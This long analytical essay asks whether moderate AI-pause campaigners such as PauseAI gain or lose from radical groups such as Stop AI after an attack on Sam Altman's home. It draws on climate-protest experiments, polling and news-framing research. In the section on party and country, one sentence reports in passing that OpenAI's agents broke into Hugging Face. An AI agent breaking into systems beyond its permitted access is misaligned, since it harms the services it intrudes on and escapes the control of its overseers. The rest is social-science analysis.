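When KlimaAlarm distanced itself from KlimaJetzt, KlimaJetzt's radical tactics raised support for KlimaAlarm by 0.88 points, or 0.48 standard deviations. That is more than three times the gain that Simpson and colleagues found. A random person who read about the disowned vandals has about a 63% chance of supporting KlimaAlarm more than a random person who read about the disowned marchers. When KlimaAlarm endorsed KlimaJetzt, the radical tactics raised support by only 0.12 points, or 0.07 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If distancing had no influence, a gap at least this large between the two effects would arise in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The gap remained when the researchers accounted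 for age, gender, education and politics, but it explains only about 1% of the variation in support for KlimaAlarm.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that when a group distances itself from radicals, it looks less radical, which leads people to identify with it more and therefore to support it. Their analysis fits this hypothesis but cannot establish the order of the steps, because they controlled only what people read. Some participants may have come to like KlimaAlarm for another reason and then rated it as less radical and more like themselves.

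Support for KlimaAlarm was about the same when it endorsed the vandals as when it endorsed peaceful marchers, so it missed out on a gain but did not seem to lose support. I would have expected the association to do more damage. When KlimaAlarm distanced itself from the peaceful marchers, people rated its members 0.38 points less warm than when it endorsed them, though support hardly changed. Distancing helped KlimaAlarm only when the other group had visibly done something wrong.

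Support for KlimaJetzt fell sharply when it used radical tactics, from 3.38 to 2.13, as support for radical groups usually does. The moderates' gain was therefore not necessarily a gain for climate activism as a whole.

The experiment has no version in which KlimaAlarm stays silent, although most real groups stay silent most of the time. Simpson's silent moderates gained 0.14 standard deviations, which is between the Austrian figures for endorsing and distancing and is closer to endorsing. That would suggest that most of the benefit comes from openly distancing. But this comparison combines experiments that used different questions in two countries, and the French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain for moderates.

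KlimaJetzt and KlimaAlarm were separate organisations in all four versions, so the results concern what moderates say about radicals, not whether the two groups share members or money. Their names were about as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI. Participants still told the groups apart, but they had just read a text that described both. The sample also included only 96 women over 65, though the researchers wanted 176.

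KlimaJetzt never answered back, either. Real radicals do, and they have friends in the moderate group.

### The women's movement in Texas

In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied real organisations that fell out with each other in the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. During that time, organised women campaigned for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment to the state constitution, and voters adopted the amendment in 1972.

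McCammon and her co-authors found that conflict inside the movement helped it win. One group distanced itself from another to get the support of the political elite. Distancing itself contributed to a radical flank effect and opened up a political system that had been largely closed to the activists.

The audience here was politicians, whereas the Austrians were ordinary members of the public. Politicians have to defend their support for a group, which is easier if they can say its members are not the troublemakers. The article's title resembles a question that a Texan legislator might have asked a visiting campaigner, and women who had already distanced themselves from the radicals could answer no.

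The Texas case is a single example from a movement that won, and movements that quarrelled and lost might point to a different conclusion. Other things also changed in those years. Congress approved a federal Equal Rights Amendment in 1972, which would have made a state amendment look less daring whatever the Texan groups thought of each other. The case is most useful as a check on the experiment, because it shows that distancing can help moderates when real radicals are free to reply and the quarrel lasts for years.

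### What distancing costs

Public quarrels between activists take up time and press attention that could have gone to their cause. An appeal published by Resilience (2026) asks climate activists to accept "pluralism in strategy and tone" instead, with room for both those who want to sound the alarm loudly and those who prefer a measured approach. Nobody knows beforehand which approach will work, so there is a good case for keeping several going.

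Distancing also drives people out of moderate groups. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, said of Stop AI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI kept its rule against lawbreaking, but it lost two committed organisers and any say over what they did next.

People who leave a group may be more dangerous outside it. PauseAI and Stop AI both made a version of this argument after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. PauseAI warned that without peaceful channels, people with legitimate concerns might act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Stop AI's experience gives little support to either policy. According to the group, the accused man had joined its public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking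 about violence would get him banned. Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The threat of a ban kept talk of violence off the forum, but if the prosecutors are right, it did not change his mind.

A denial can also confirm what opponents say. After the attacks, PauseAI wrote in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that "We are not so-called doomers". Critics use "doomer" for anyone who thinks AI may well kill everybody, including many scientists whom PauseAI cites. By rejecting the label, PauseAI accepted that it was an insult, one that still applied to those scientists.

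### Whether to speak, stay silent or show solidarity

Moderates who denounce an obscure radical group advertise it, so silence has a clear advantage when hardly anyone has heard of the radicals. But Just Stop Oil was already well known. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, the survey about the M25 blockades, put awareness of the group at 87% of the British public before the campaign, although the researchers thought this figure was too high. If Friends of the Earth had denounced Just Stop Oil, it would probably have given the group little extra publicity. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% over the period.

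The Austrian experiment complicates the case for silence, because everyone in it read about the radicals, and KlimaAlarm did best in the version where it disowned vandals. I doubt that this result carries over to real life, so I wouldn't conclude that moderates should seek out radicals to disown. Someone who half-remembers a headline a month later may recall that a climate group had something to do with vandalism and forget that the group disowned the vandals.

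The same experiment gives some support for solidarity, since KlimaAlarm lost nothing by endorsing radical tactics. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. A foundation's board or a legislator has a reputation to protect and would probably be less forgiving, as the Texan politicians seem to have been. Activists who value solidarity may also be willing to accept losses for it, out of loyalty rather than strategy.

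On balance, the evidence favours moderates distancing themselves from radicals when the audience already knows what the radicals did and disapproves of it. Staying silent looks better for a lawful march or a group of 20 people. Moderates can distance themselves from the radicals' actions, as KlimaAlarm did in the Austrian experiment, without attacking the people involved or the cause they share.

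### How far apart the AI groups are

PauseAI has put a lot of effort into keeping its organisation separate from radicals. Its code of conduct requires protesters to stay nonviolent, obey the law, avoid anything that would harm the movement's reputation, and report other people's breaches to the organisers. According to Goldman, Elmore's organisation vets volunteers and controls its messaging tightly to avoid any link with extreme views.

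PauseAI also wants to grow, which makes it harder to stay separate from radicals. It describes itself as transparent by default, with open meetings and a Discord server that anyone can join. The man accused of attacking Altman's house joined that server. Elmore pointed out that it belonged to the global organisation and was not one of the channels PauseAI US uses for organising. She was right, but a newspaper reader would need to know that there are two PauseAIs and that the one in the headline was not hers. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that no disclaimer would separate the two in people's minds unless one of them changed its name. The commenter also said this may not need solving, since each benefits from the other's good deeds.

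The groups also protest together. PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly organised the London march of February 2026, although Pull the Plug advocates direct action, which other AI campaigns have rejected, according to the Guardian report in Formosa Deportiva. "We do not agree on everything," Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd, according to Transformer. He argued that it meant more when people with such different concerns all wanted to slow down. His speech showed both distance and solidarity, but diners watching the march from a burger restaurant saw one crowd.

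In San Francisco the following month, members of PauseAI joined the Stop the AI Race march, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. So did Reichstadter, whom Elmore says she had thrown out, and Sizemore said that Stop AI also took part. The march was lawful, so nobody broke PauseAI's rule. But a company could have used a photograph of the march to portray the groups as a single movement.

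Funding links the protesters to the moderate institutes. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter inspired PauseAI's name. But Fournes has written that other moderates, such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. He says that this hides some of PauseAI's support. To Bengio's audience PauseAI is the radical flank, so Fournes is describing how distancing harms the radicals.

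PauseAI and Stop AI are closer ideologically than organisationally, and the ideological gap may have shrunk. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. PauseAI used to call for a temporary pause, but it dropped "temporary" from its public statement because some people thought the word implied that the pause would be short. It now calls for a pause on training the most powerful systems "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Unlike a permanent ban, this pause could end if those conditions were met, but someone who thinks they may never be met would see little difference between the two demands.

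I don't think a passer-by could tell the moderates' slogans from the radicals' either. Stop AI has carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", according to Morgan. In a 2024 documentary, Elmore held up a sign that read "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI."

### What the groups said after the attack

Both moderates and radicals condemned the petrol bomb. PauseAI called the attacks "morally wrong" and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. Stop AI wrote that it did not condone any violence, according to Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, told readers of his newsletter post *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nothing hurts their cause more than violence.

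At least one advocate, who wrote *You can't trust violence*, had done more than speak out before the attack. In 2025, this advocate phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them about Kirchner, who had disappeared after indicating that he might turn violent against OpenAI. Such a warning is an especially convincing way for moderates to distance themselves from radicals, but it is also especially likely to feel like betrayal to former friends.

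Stop AI had to distance itself from its own founders. After the attack, it announced that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, though in Morgan's account both men left. Like most groups, Stop AI calls someone else the radical, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell where the radical flank begins.

These statements separated the moderates from the radicals on tactics about as clearly as words could, but they could not separate them on beliefs. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but raises "the stakes about doom", and that such talk can radicalise anxious young people. A code of conduct would not resolve her objection, which is to the argument the whole movement shares. Some online commentators tell people who fear extinction that they would be bombing AI companies if they really believed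 it was coming.

PauseAI responded by repeating the argument and supporting it with Altman's own remark that if we get AI wrong, it could be "lights out for all of us", and with scientists who share the fear. That seems wise, because critics can hardly call Altman an extremist. But Mowshowitz admits that it will get harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats, and PauseAI has the same problem.

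### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

News coverage of the attack gave most readers little help in telling the moderates from the radicals. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) first ran an update with a heading that called the suspect a likely "Pause AI follower". Later the same day it added PauseAI's statement that he was not one of its activists, but left the old heading underneath. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) mentioned "groups that aim to stop the development of AI" without naming any. A reader would have learned that such groups protest outside OpenAI, but not that some obey the law and others chain doors. Goldman's article explained the split in detail, but it was about the groups themselves, so people who already follow the subject are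 more likely to read it.

News coverage can leave out the organisations even outside a crisis. When Tom's Hardware covered Elliot Callender's hunger strike in November, it named no group behind him and described the views of "many AI opponents" together, from job losses to doomsday. A hunger strike with no group behind it can draw attention to the issue, but it gives PauseAI no rival organisation to look moderate beside.

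Nobody seems to have published a poll of whether people recognise the AI campaign groups by name. In March, Caltech (2026) and the polling company YouGov asked 2,187 registered American voters which of ten technology and AI companies they had heard of. Pollsters could just as easily ask about campaign groups. They should include an invented group to measure how many people claim to recognise any plausible name, and then ask which groups have blocked a company's doors.

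I suspect few people would pass that test, since PauseAI and Stop AI are tiny and neither has done anything as conspicuous as stopping traffic around London. If so, the contrast between the two groups currently has very little effect on the general public, and people who hear about a blockade or an attack will mostly associate it with "anti-AI protesters".

Officials and specialist journalists are better placed to tell moderates from radicals. Elmore was on her way to meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and the people she met could ask her about it directly. Officials and journalists can also check PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking, as the politicians in Texas may have been able to do.

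Elmore told Goldman that as AI becomes a major national issue, people will find it harder to paint all the campaigners "with one brush". More coverage could help people tell the groups apart, but similar names won't help. Stop AI padlocked OpenAI's doors, while Stop the AI Race has held only lawful marches.

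## Whether the public already sympathises with the goal

Two people who both know that PauseAI had nothing to do with the padlock on OpenAI's door can still react to it in opposite ways if one already wants AI development to slow down and the other doesn't. When researchers measure a flank effect across a whole country, they average the reactions of sympathisers (people who want roughly what the movement wants), opponents and undecided people, so the average can be zero even if many people changed their minds in opposite directions.

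In the town with the incinerator, a mother who has been writing to the council about fumes already has her own reasons for wanting filters. She learns nothing about the smoke from a blockade, though she may wonder whether it will help. A neighbour who has never thought about the smoke hears of the problem and the blockaders at the same time, so his opinion of them can easily become his opinion of the problem. A man who works at the plant already opposed the filters, and he can now say that the people who want them are hooligans.

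### Whether sympathisers forgive the radicals

The mother's opinion of the blockaders themselves is harder to predict. She might forgive them, because she agrees that the fumes are dangerous and understands why someone would lose patience. Or she might be angrier with them than anyone else in town, because they are acting in her name. Dasch and colleagues expected sympathisers to react more strongly than opponents. A sympathiser can feel close to an activist group to begin with, so the group's conduct can change how close she feels, whereas an opponent would not join the group whatever its tactics.

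Evidence for forgiveness comes from the Netherlands, where both farmers and climate activists have blocked highways. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025), in *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, had 2,528 Dutch people each read two short descriptions of protests. The researchers randomly varied whether the protesters were climate activists or farmers, and whether they gathered on a field set aside for demonstrations, blocked a highway or vandalised state property. In some versions, protesters also assaulted police officers.

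People supported the farmers' disruptive protests in 31% of cases and the climate activists' in about 15%. Right-leaning people were on average neutral about farmers who attacked the police, and slightly in favour of farmers who blocked a highway. The farmers started with more support, but disruption lowered it by about as much as it lowered the activists', so people were no more lenient towards the side they liked. On a scale from 0 to 1, blocking a highway lowered support by 0.07, while being a farmer raised it by 0.12. On average, then, farmers who blocked a highway would still have more support than climate activists who stayed on the field.

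The Dutch experiment can't separate the effect of agreeing with the farmers from the effect of liking them, and most people in the sample liked farmers better than climate activists. An American experiment by Bugden, which De Kleer and colleagues summarise, avoids that problem because it was only about climate protest. Peaceful protests raised support for the movement among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. If opponents don't warm to a movement that protests peacefully, moderates have little to gain among them by looking peaceful next to radicals.

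### Sympathetic readers and a violent flank

To test their prediction, Dasch and colleagues used invented newspaper articles. In the mixed version, a larger peaceful group protested alongside a smaller violent one. The wholly peaceful version described the larger group in the same words, so any difference in how people rated that group came from the group beside it.

In the British catering experiment, the larger group was called PlanetVeg and the smaller one SuperGreens. Average support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 on a 7-point scale when SuperGreens harassed people who refused to sign a petition and injured a security guard at a demonstration, and 3.36 when SuperGreens did neither. The gain was 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found.

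The researchers had also planned to compare sympathisers with opponents, but they found hardly any opponents. They measured sympathy by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Over-consumption is posing a serious risk to humankind", and only 6.8% scored at or below the middle of the scale, even though nearly half the sample called themselves conservative. Almost everybody agrees with broad statements of concern, so such statements are a poor way to tell who will stick with a cause.

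Opinions varied more in the American fracking experiment. Its two groups, Green Uintah and Stop Fracking, had been a single group but split over tactics, much as PauseAI and Stop AI did. In the violent versions, Stop Fracking's demonstration became a riot and its members vandalised the mayor's house. Green Uintah's average rose from 3.56 to 3.83, a gain small enough to be chance (p = 0.156). Stop Fracking's fell from 2.70 to 1.91 when it appeared beside a peaceful group instead of another violent one. Dasch and colleagues suspect that the history of the split may explain why the moderates gained in Britain but not clearly in America.

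The table shows the researchers' regression predictions for two kinds of reader. The sympathiser scores one standard deviation above average on the sympathy questions, about 6.7 out of 7. The other reader scores one standard deviation below average, about 3.4. Dasch and colleagues call the second group resistant, but "lukewarm" is closer because 3.4 is only slightly below neutral.

| Group and circumstances | Support from a sympathiser | Support from a lukewarm reader |
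|---|---|---|
| Green Uintah, beside a peaceful group | 4.65 | 2.56 |
| Green Uintah, beside a violent group | 5.17 | 2.60 |
| Stop Fracking, peaceful, beside a peaceful group | 4.74 | 2.52 |
| Stop Fracking, violent, beside a violent group | 3.44 | 1.81 |
| Stop Fracking, violent, beside a peaceful group | 2.57 | 1.36 |

Only sympathisers gave Green Uintah extra support for being the peaceful group. They also lowered their support for Stop Fracking by more than two points because of its violence, compared with a little over one point among lukewarm readers. Yet they ended up supporting the violent group about as much as lukewarm readers supported the peaceful one. This resembles the Dutch pattern, and it means both predictions about sympathisers can be right, that they react more strongly to violence and that they still think better of the violent group than other people do.

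This result needs some caution because the support scale starts at 1, so lukewarm readers had little support to withdraw. Support here means willingness to join, donate or share posts. If we count only points above the minimum, violence reduced support for Stop Fracking by about 58% among sympathisers and 76% among the lukewarm, which suggests the lukewarm reacted more strongly.

Sympathetic and lukewarm readers clearly differed in how they responded to violent tactics (p = 0.001). The evidence that they differed in how much extra support they gave the moderates is weaker (p = 0.107), even though the gain was significant among sympathisers and absent among the lukewarm.

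### An attempt to repeat the result

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found no significant gain for the moderate group, PlanetVeg. Support for PlanetVeg was 0.03 standard deviations higher when it was presented alongside a violent group, SuperGreens (p = 0.86), and identification with PlanetVeg was slightly lower. Participants noticed that SuperGreens was violent, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

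With a sample of only 127, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations to a gain of nearly 0.4. That more or less rules out the original gain of 0.50, but not the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues measured. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 1,600 people. Kane also points out that 27% of the new sample were conservative, compared with 48% of the original, and that by chance the people who read the peaceful version were better educated.

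The moderates' gain grew by 0.29 points for each extra point of sympathy with the goal in Kane's sample and by 0.15 in the fracking experiment, though neither result was significant on its own. Averaging the two, with more weight on the larger study, gives about 0.18, which chance would produce roughly one time in 30. The average combines studies of two different topics and leaves out the British experiment, where almost everyone sympathised, so it is mainly a reason to run a larger study.

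### Before and after the M25 blockade

Real protests reach people who would never read an article about one. For a study of Just Stop Oil's M25 blockade, YouGov surveyed 1,741 British people on Friday 4 November 2022, three days before the blockade began, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*). Ostarek and his colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

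According to Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, average support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 4.35 to 4.41, and average identification with it rose from 3.98 to 4.06. Average support for climate policies rose more, from 4.28 to 4.49. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, reports in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* that the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. But Social Change Lab gives those figures for support for the group's goals, and reports a smaller rise of 2.6 points in support for the group itself.

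Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 extra points of support, but awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. If both figures are in the survey's own units, awareness accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support, and something else produced the other two-thirds.

Sympathy mattered more for views on policies. The questions covered Just Stop Oil's own demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, and milder ideas such as government money for home insulation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for these policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and less support among those who identified with it weakly. When the researchers compared different people at the same time, this split was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).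 But, as a reader pointed out to them, people who know a lot about climate groups differ from others in many ways. When they looked instead at how each person's answers changed over the fortnight, the same pattern appeared but was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.14). Social Change Lab describes the polarisation as small and uncertain, which seems right.

The study had no control group of people who lived through the same fortnight without the blockade. The United Nations climate summit, COP27, ran from 6 to 18 November and could have raised interest in everything the survey asked about. Social Change Lab replies that the survey should then have found a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, and it didn't. This is partly convincing, but someone who followed climate news that week would also have heard more from Friends of the Earth.

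Answers to the awareness question are also unreliable, since around 60% of people said they had heard of an organisation that didn't exist. Some of those who reported greater awareness in the second survey may have remembered the organisations from the first. The survey also described the two groups side by side, which would sharpen the contrast between them.

Becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil did not make people more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth or donate to it. The researchers found a change in willingness to act after Just Stop Oil's protests at oil depots in April 2022. They suggest that people saw more sense in disrupting the oil industry than in stopping commuters. A blockade at an AI company's door is more like the depot protests than like stopping commuters.

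### What opponents do

The evidence on opponents is more mixed than the M25 study implies. The review by Shuman and colleagues suggested that disruptive protest may move resistant people towards a policy better than lawful protest does. Dasch and colleagues cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, in which living near a mix of peaceful and violent protests predicted more support for the protesters' main demands among conservatives. The Climate Emergency Fund's review describes a German study in which climate protests made people slightly more likely to say they were concerned, mainly because unconcerned people changed their minds. The study found no backlash in any part of the population. The fund supports disruptive protest, so it has reason to prefer such studies, but Anthropocene also reports no backlash against the cause in a politically representative sample of 511 British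 people.

None of these studies covers how politicians use a protest afterwards. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) follows British opinion through the whole of the group's three-year campaign. Only 16% of people viewed Just Stop Oil favourably (33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters), yet worry about climate change held steady throughout. In the paper's own survey, 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue, as did 74% of 2019 Conservative voters.

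Just Stop Oil's specific demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, fared worse. In May 2023 more people supported the ban than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the shift came from people who had voted Conservative, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards the ban. By February 2025 supporters were ahead again.

Berglund and colleagues doubt that the protests changed those minds. In a small survey of 250 people that July, only 17 could say with reasonable accuracy what Just Stop Oil wanted. But the Conservative government was defending new licences on grounds of energy security, and one of its ministers called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Conservative voters heard from a party they trusted that the ban was a radical idea. Politicians had linked the ban to Just Stop Oil for people who hadn't made that association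 themselves.

### How the mix of people changes the result

The same protest can help moderates in one country and do nothing for them in another, because countries differ in how many people already sympathise with the goal. In an invented example, a blockade raises support for a moderate group by 6 points among sympathisers, does not change it among undecided people, and lowers it by 9 points among opponents.

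| | Sympathisers (+6) | Undecided (0) | Opponents (−9) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Country B | 50% | 30% | 20% | +1.2 |

In country A, the sympathisers add 1.8 points to the average (30% of 6) and the opponents take away 1.8 (20% of 9). In country B, the sympathisers add 3.0 points and the opponents still take away 1.8. If people react this way, the moderates gain on average whenever sympathisers outnumber opponents by more than three to two.

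A pollster in country A would report that the blockade had no effect, although half the population had changed their views. The moderates might still be better off, since most of their donors and volunteers are sympathisers. There are so many undecided people that if they moved just one point against the moderates, the average in country A would fall to −0.5.

The loss among opponents is the least certain of the invented figures. In the fracking experiment, lukewarm readers did not lower their support for the moderates. If opponents behave the same way, the moderates gain in both countries. A loss of support is more plausible for a policy, as the licence ban showed.

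### Whether Americans want AI to slow down

Judging by polls, most Americans already sympathise with slowing AI down. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% said AI development was moving too fast. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, collects polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In one, an Ipsos survey from March, 66% agreed that development needs to slow down, and in another, 77% of voters said government should do more to regulate AI.

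In a Fox News poll, 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too fast, 3 in 10 said the pace was about right, and 6% said it was too slow. If we treat these three groups as sympathisers, undecided people and opponents and apply the invented reactions, a blockade would raise support for PauseAI by about 3 points. But someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may never have thought about it before. The poll is also consistent with only 20% of voters being firm sympathisers, 20% opposing any serious slowdown once somebody explained the downsides, and the other 60% being undecided. In that case, the same blockade would lower support by 0.6 points.

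Answers also depend on what the question mentions. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology industry group TechNet, found that 69% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. A poll a month later, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. If both polls are accurate, at least 49% of voters want careful development and also worry about other countries moving faster. Those voters could support or oppose a pause, depending on which concern a campaigner or company raises first.

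Still, the December question mentioned competition with China, and people favoured caution by a wide margin, which suggests that the wish for care is not just a reflex. However, careful development is a much milder goal than a halt, and none of the questions quoted here asked about a pause. The closest to a specific policy was in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, where 68% of people backed a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. That policy would suit a think tank better than PauseAI.

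People's reasons for wanting AI to slow down may also differ from the protesters'. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one. Someone with those worries shares a goal with Stop AI, at least for now, but might not see protesters with a banner about everybody dying as being on their side. By Dasch and colleagues' reasoning, such a person wouldn't feel close enough to the movement to react strongly to its tactics. Pull the Plug, which campaigns on immediate harms, may have more sympathisers of this kind than groups that talk only about extinction.

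### Party and country

Many people in both American parties want AI regulated. Support for the formal review was 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. In Public Citizen's collection, 75% of Republicans wanted more regulation, almost the same share as among voters overall. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats held largely the same views on AI's progress and promise.

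Voters also don't clearly favour one party on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked in April who would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 33% said both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them.

This should help moderates, because there is no large block of voters who oppose AI regulation out of party loyalty, as some Conservatives came to oppose the licence ban. But a politician could try to turn one party's voters against regulation by linking it to people who chain doors shut or throw petrol bombs, and voters without firm views would be easy to sway. Republicans look somewhat easier to turn against regulation, since they are less likely than Democrats to say that AI is moving too fast, and in the Annenberg survey 32%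 of Republicans with jobs feared losing work to AI, compared with 50% of Democrats.

How long these opinions would last under pressure also depends on how important voters find AI compared with other issues. The dated polls are all from May 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so sympathy may have grown since.

All of these polls are also American. PauseAI and Pull the Plug's London marches face a different public, and British attitudes during the climate protests are only a partial guide to how it will respond. British concern about climate change survived three years of unpopular protest, but it was already high and long-standing when Just Stop Oil began. Concern about AI is newer, and no protest group has yet tested whether it would survive a week of stopped traffic.

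## How the news frames the protest

Hardly anyone sees a blockade in person, so most people learn about protests from journalists. That may help explain why so few people in Britain could say what Just Stop Oil wanted, even though the group's name strongly hints at it.

The frame of a news story is the angle from which a journalist tells it. A reporter can accurately describe a sit-in either as a demand for something or as a breach of the peace. If most reporters describe it as a breach of the peace, the public hears about the protesters' behaviour but not their demand, and the coverage may never mention moderates who make the same demand.

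### The protest paradigm

Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the idea of a "protest paradigm" in a 1984 case study of civil protests in Hong Kong. They argued that news organisations tend to uphold existing norms and institutions, and therefore to portray people who challenge them as illegitimate.

McLeod and Hertog later listed the habits that make up the paradigm, and *Triggering the Protest Paradigm* (Lee, 2014) summarises their list. Journalists who follow the paradigm dwell on violence and disruption, write in the style of crime news and point out how strange or ignorant the protesters seem. They play up the theatrical moments, neglect the issue and describe the protest as futile. They also cite public opinion against the protesters and rely on quotations from officials and their supporters.

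Journalists can frame a protest this way without disliking the protesters. The police supply names and numbers for a story about arrests, while an argument about policy takes time to understand and more space to explain. Even the norm of balance can work against protesters, because it obliges reporters to ask the protest's target for a reply.

### Which protests escape it

More recent researchers treat the paradigm as a matter of degree. Francis Lee analysed 1,767 articles about protests in four Hong Kong newspapers between 2001 and 2012. He looked at how much each article emphasised violence and disruption, whether it included the protesters' voices, and whether it quoted other people criticising or praising them.

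Coverage was more likely to follow the paradigm when protesters used radical tactics and when their target responded to the media. Coverage of protests about political matters was less negative, but conservative newspapers were more likely to follow the paradigm for these protests. He also found some evidence that coverage had become less negative over time.

An outlet's politics can affect its coverage as much as its reporting habits do. Lee cites an earlier study that found the left-leaning MSNBC was more likely than Fox to portray the conservative Tea Party movement as idiotic. So the paradigm is not simply a bias against the left.

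The longest British record partly confirms the original idea. Gruber (2022) coded the main frames in 27,496 articles about domestic protest from eight national newspapers over 26 years. Most articles used frames linked to the protest paradigm, and their share stayed stable throughout. But a substantial and growing number used frames that made the protest look legitimate, sometimes alongside hostile ones.

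*Measuring the Protest Paradigm*, a preprint on news-wire reports from Latin America and Southern Europe, compares language models with other automated methods for identifying how the news frames protests. The methods agreed well on concrete frames such as violence, but poorly on interpretive ones such as "righteous struggle". Counts of sympathetic coverage therefore deserve more caution than counts of coverage that focuses on violence.

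The definition may also be out of date. Jiménez-Martínez, Orchard and Herrada (2025) argue that the paradigm should be reassessed, partly because demonstrators now mix legal and illegal tactics while authorities claim to protect the right to protest.

*Effects of Mass Media Framing of Protest Movements* (Teresa, 2022), a meta-analysis of 29 studies, found an average correlation of 0.352. But it combines studies of news articles with studies of their readers, and individual correlations are as far apart as −0.61 and 0.81. We therefore can't use the average to estimate how strongly tactics affect coverage or how strongly coverage affects readers.

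### How a frame reaches the moderates

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) describes the path from protest to politics in four steps. Activists choose a tactic, the police or vigilantes react, journalists decide whether and how to cover the event, and politicians and the public respond to the coverage. For a flank effect to occur, people's opinion of the event must also change their opinion of moderates who may not have been there.

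In July 1962, the police chief in Albany, Georgia, had deliberately restrained his officers during a mostly nonviolent campaign against segregation. When some people threw bricks, bottles and rocks at the police, The New York Times reported it on its front page. Martin Luther King and other leaders then paused the protests and declared a day of penance.

The following year, the same newspaper called the March on Washington the greatest assembly for a redress of grievances that the capital had ever seen, and reported that there had been no violence.

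In the town with the incinerator, a reporter who frames the blockade as a dispute about fumes has a reason to phone the residents' association. Readers then learn that a milder group wants filters, and that group can benefit from the contrast with the blockaders. A reporter who frames the blockade as a crime phones the police, who have no reason to bring up filters. Readers then learn about the blockade but not about a moderate group to compare it with. A hostile frame can therefore hurt moderates even if the article never criticizes them.

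### Two German climate groups

*From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (2025), by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, analysed 6,632 articles from 21 German news sources about two well-known climate groups. Fridays for Future grew out of school strikes and mostly held marches, while the Last Generation blocked roads. The researchers used automated methods to identify frames and emotions, then checked and refined the results by reading articles.

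Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, by the same research group, reports that journalists usually connected Fridays for Future with its demands and political goals. In contrast, every kind of outlet framed the Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime. Coverage focused more on whether the group was entitled to block roads than on why it did so.

Right-leaning, populist and tabloid media depicted protest as criminal or extremist more often than other outlets did. The conservative broadsheet FAZ, the tabloid Bild and two outlets further to the right, Junge Freiheit and Tichys Einblick, used the angriest language, even about Fridays for Future. Quality newspapers discussed the group's goals in terms of climate justice, while right-wing populist outlets tended to portray all climate protest as criminal.

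Readers of a quality newspaper therefore saw the two groups treated differently, which is necessary for contrast, while readers of a right-wing populist site saw both groups portrayed as criminals, which made association more likely. This is an inference, because Meyer and his co-authors studied the articles, not their readers.

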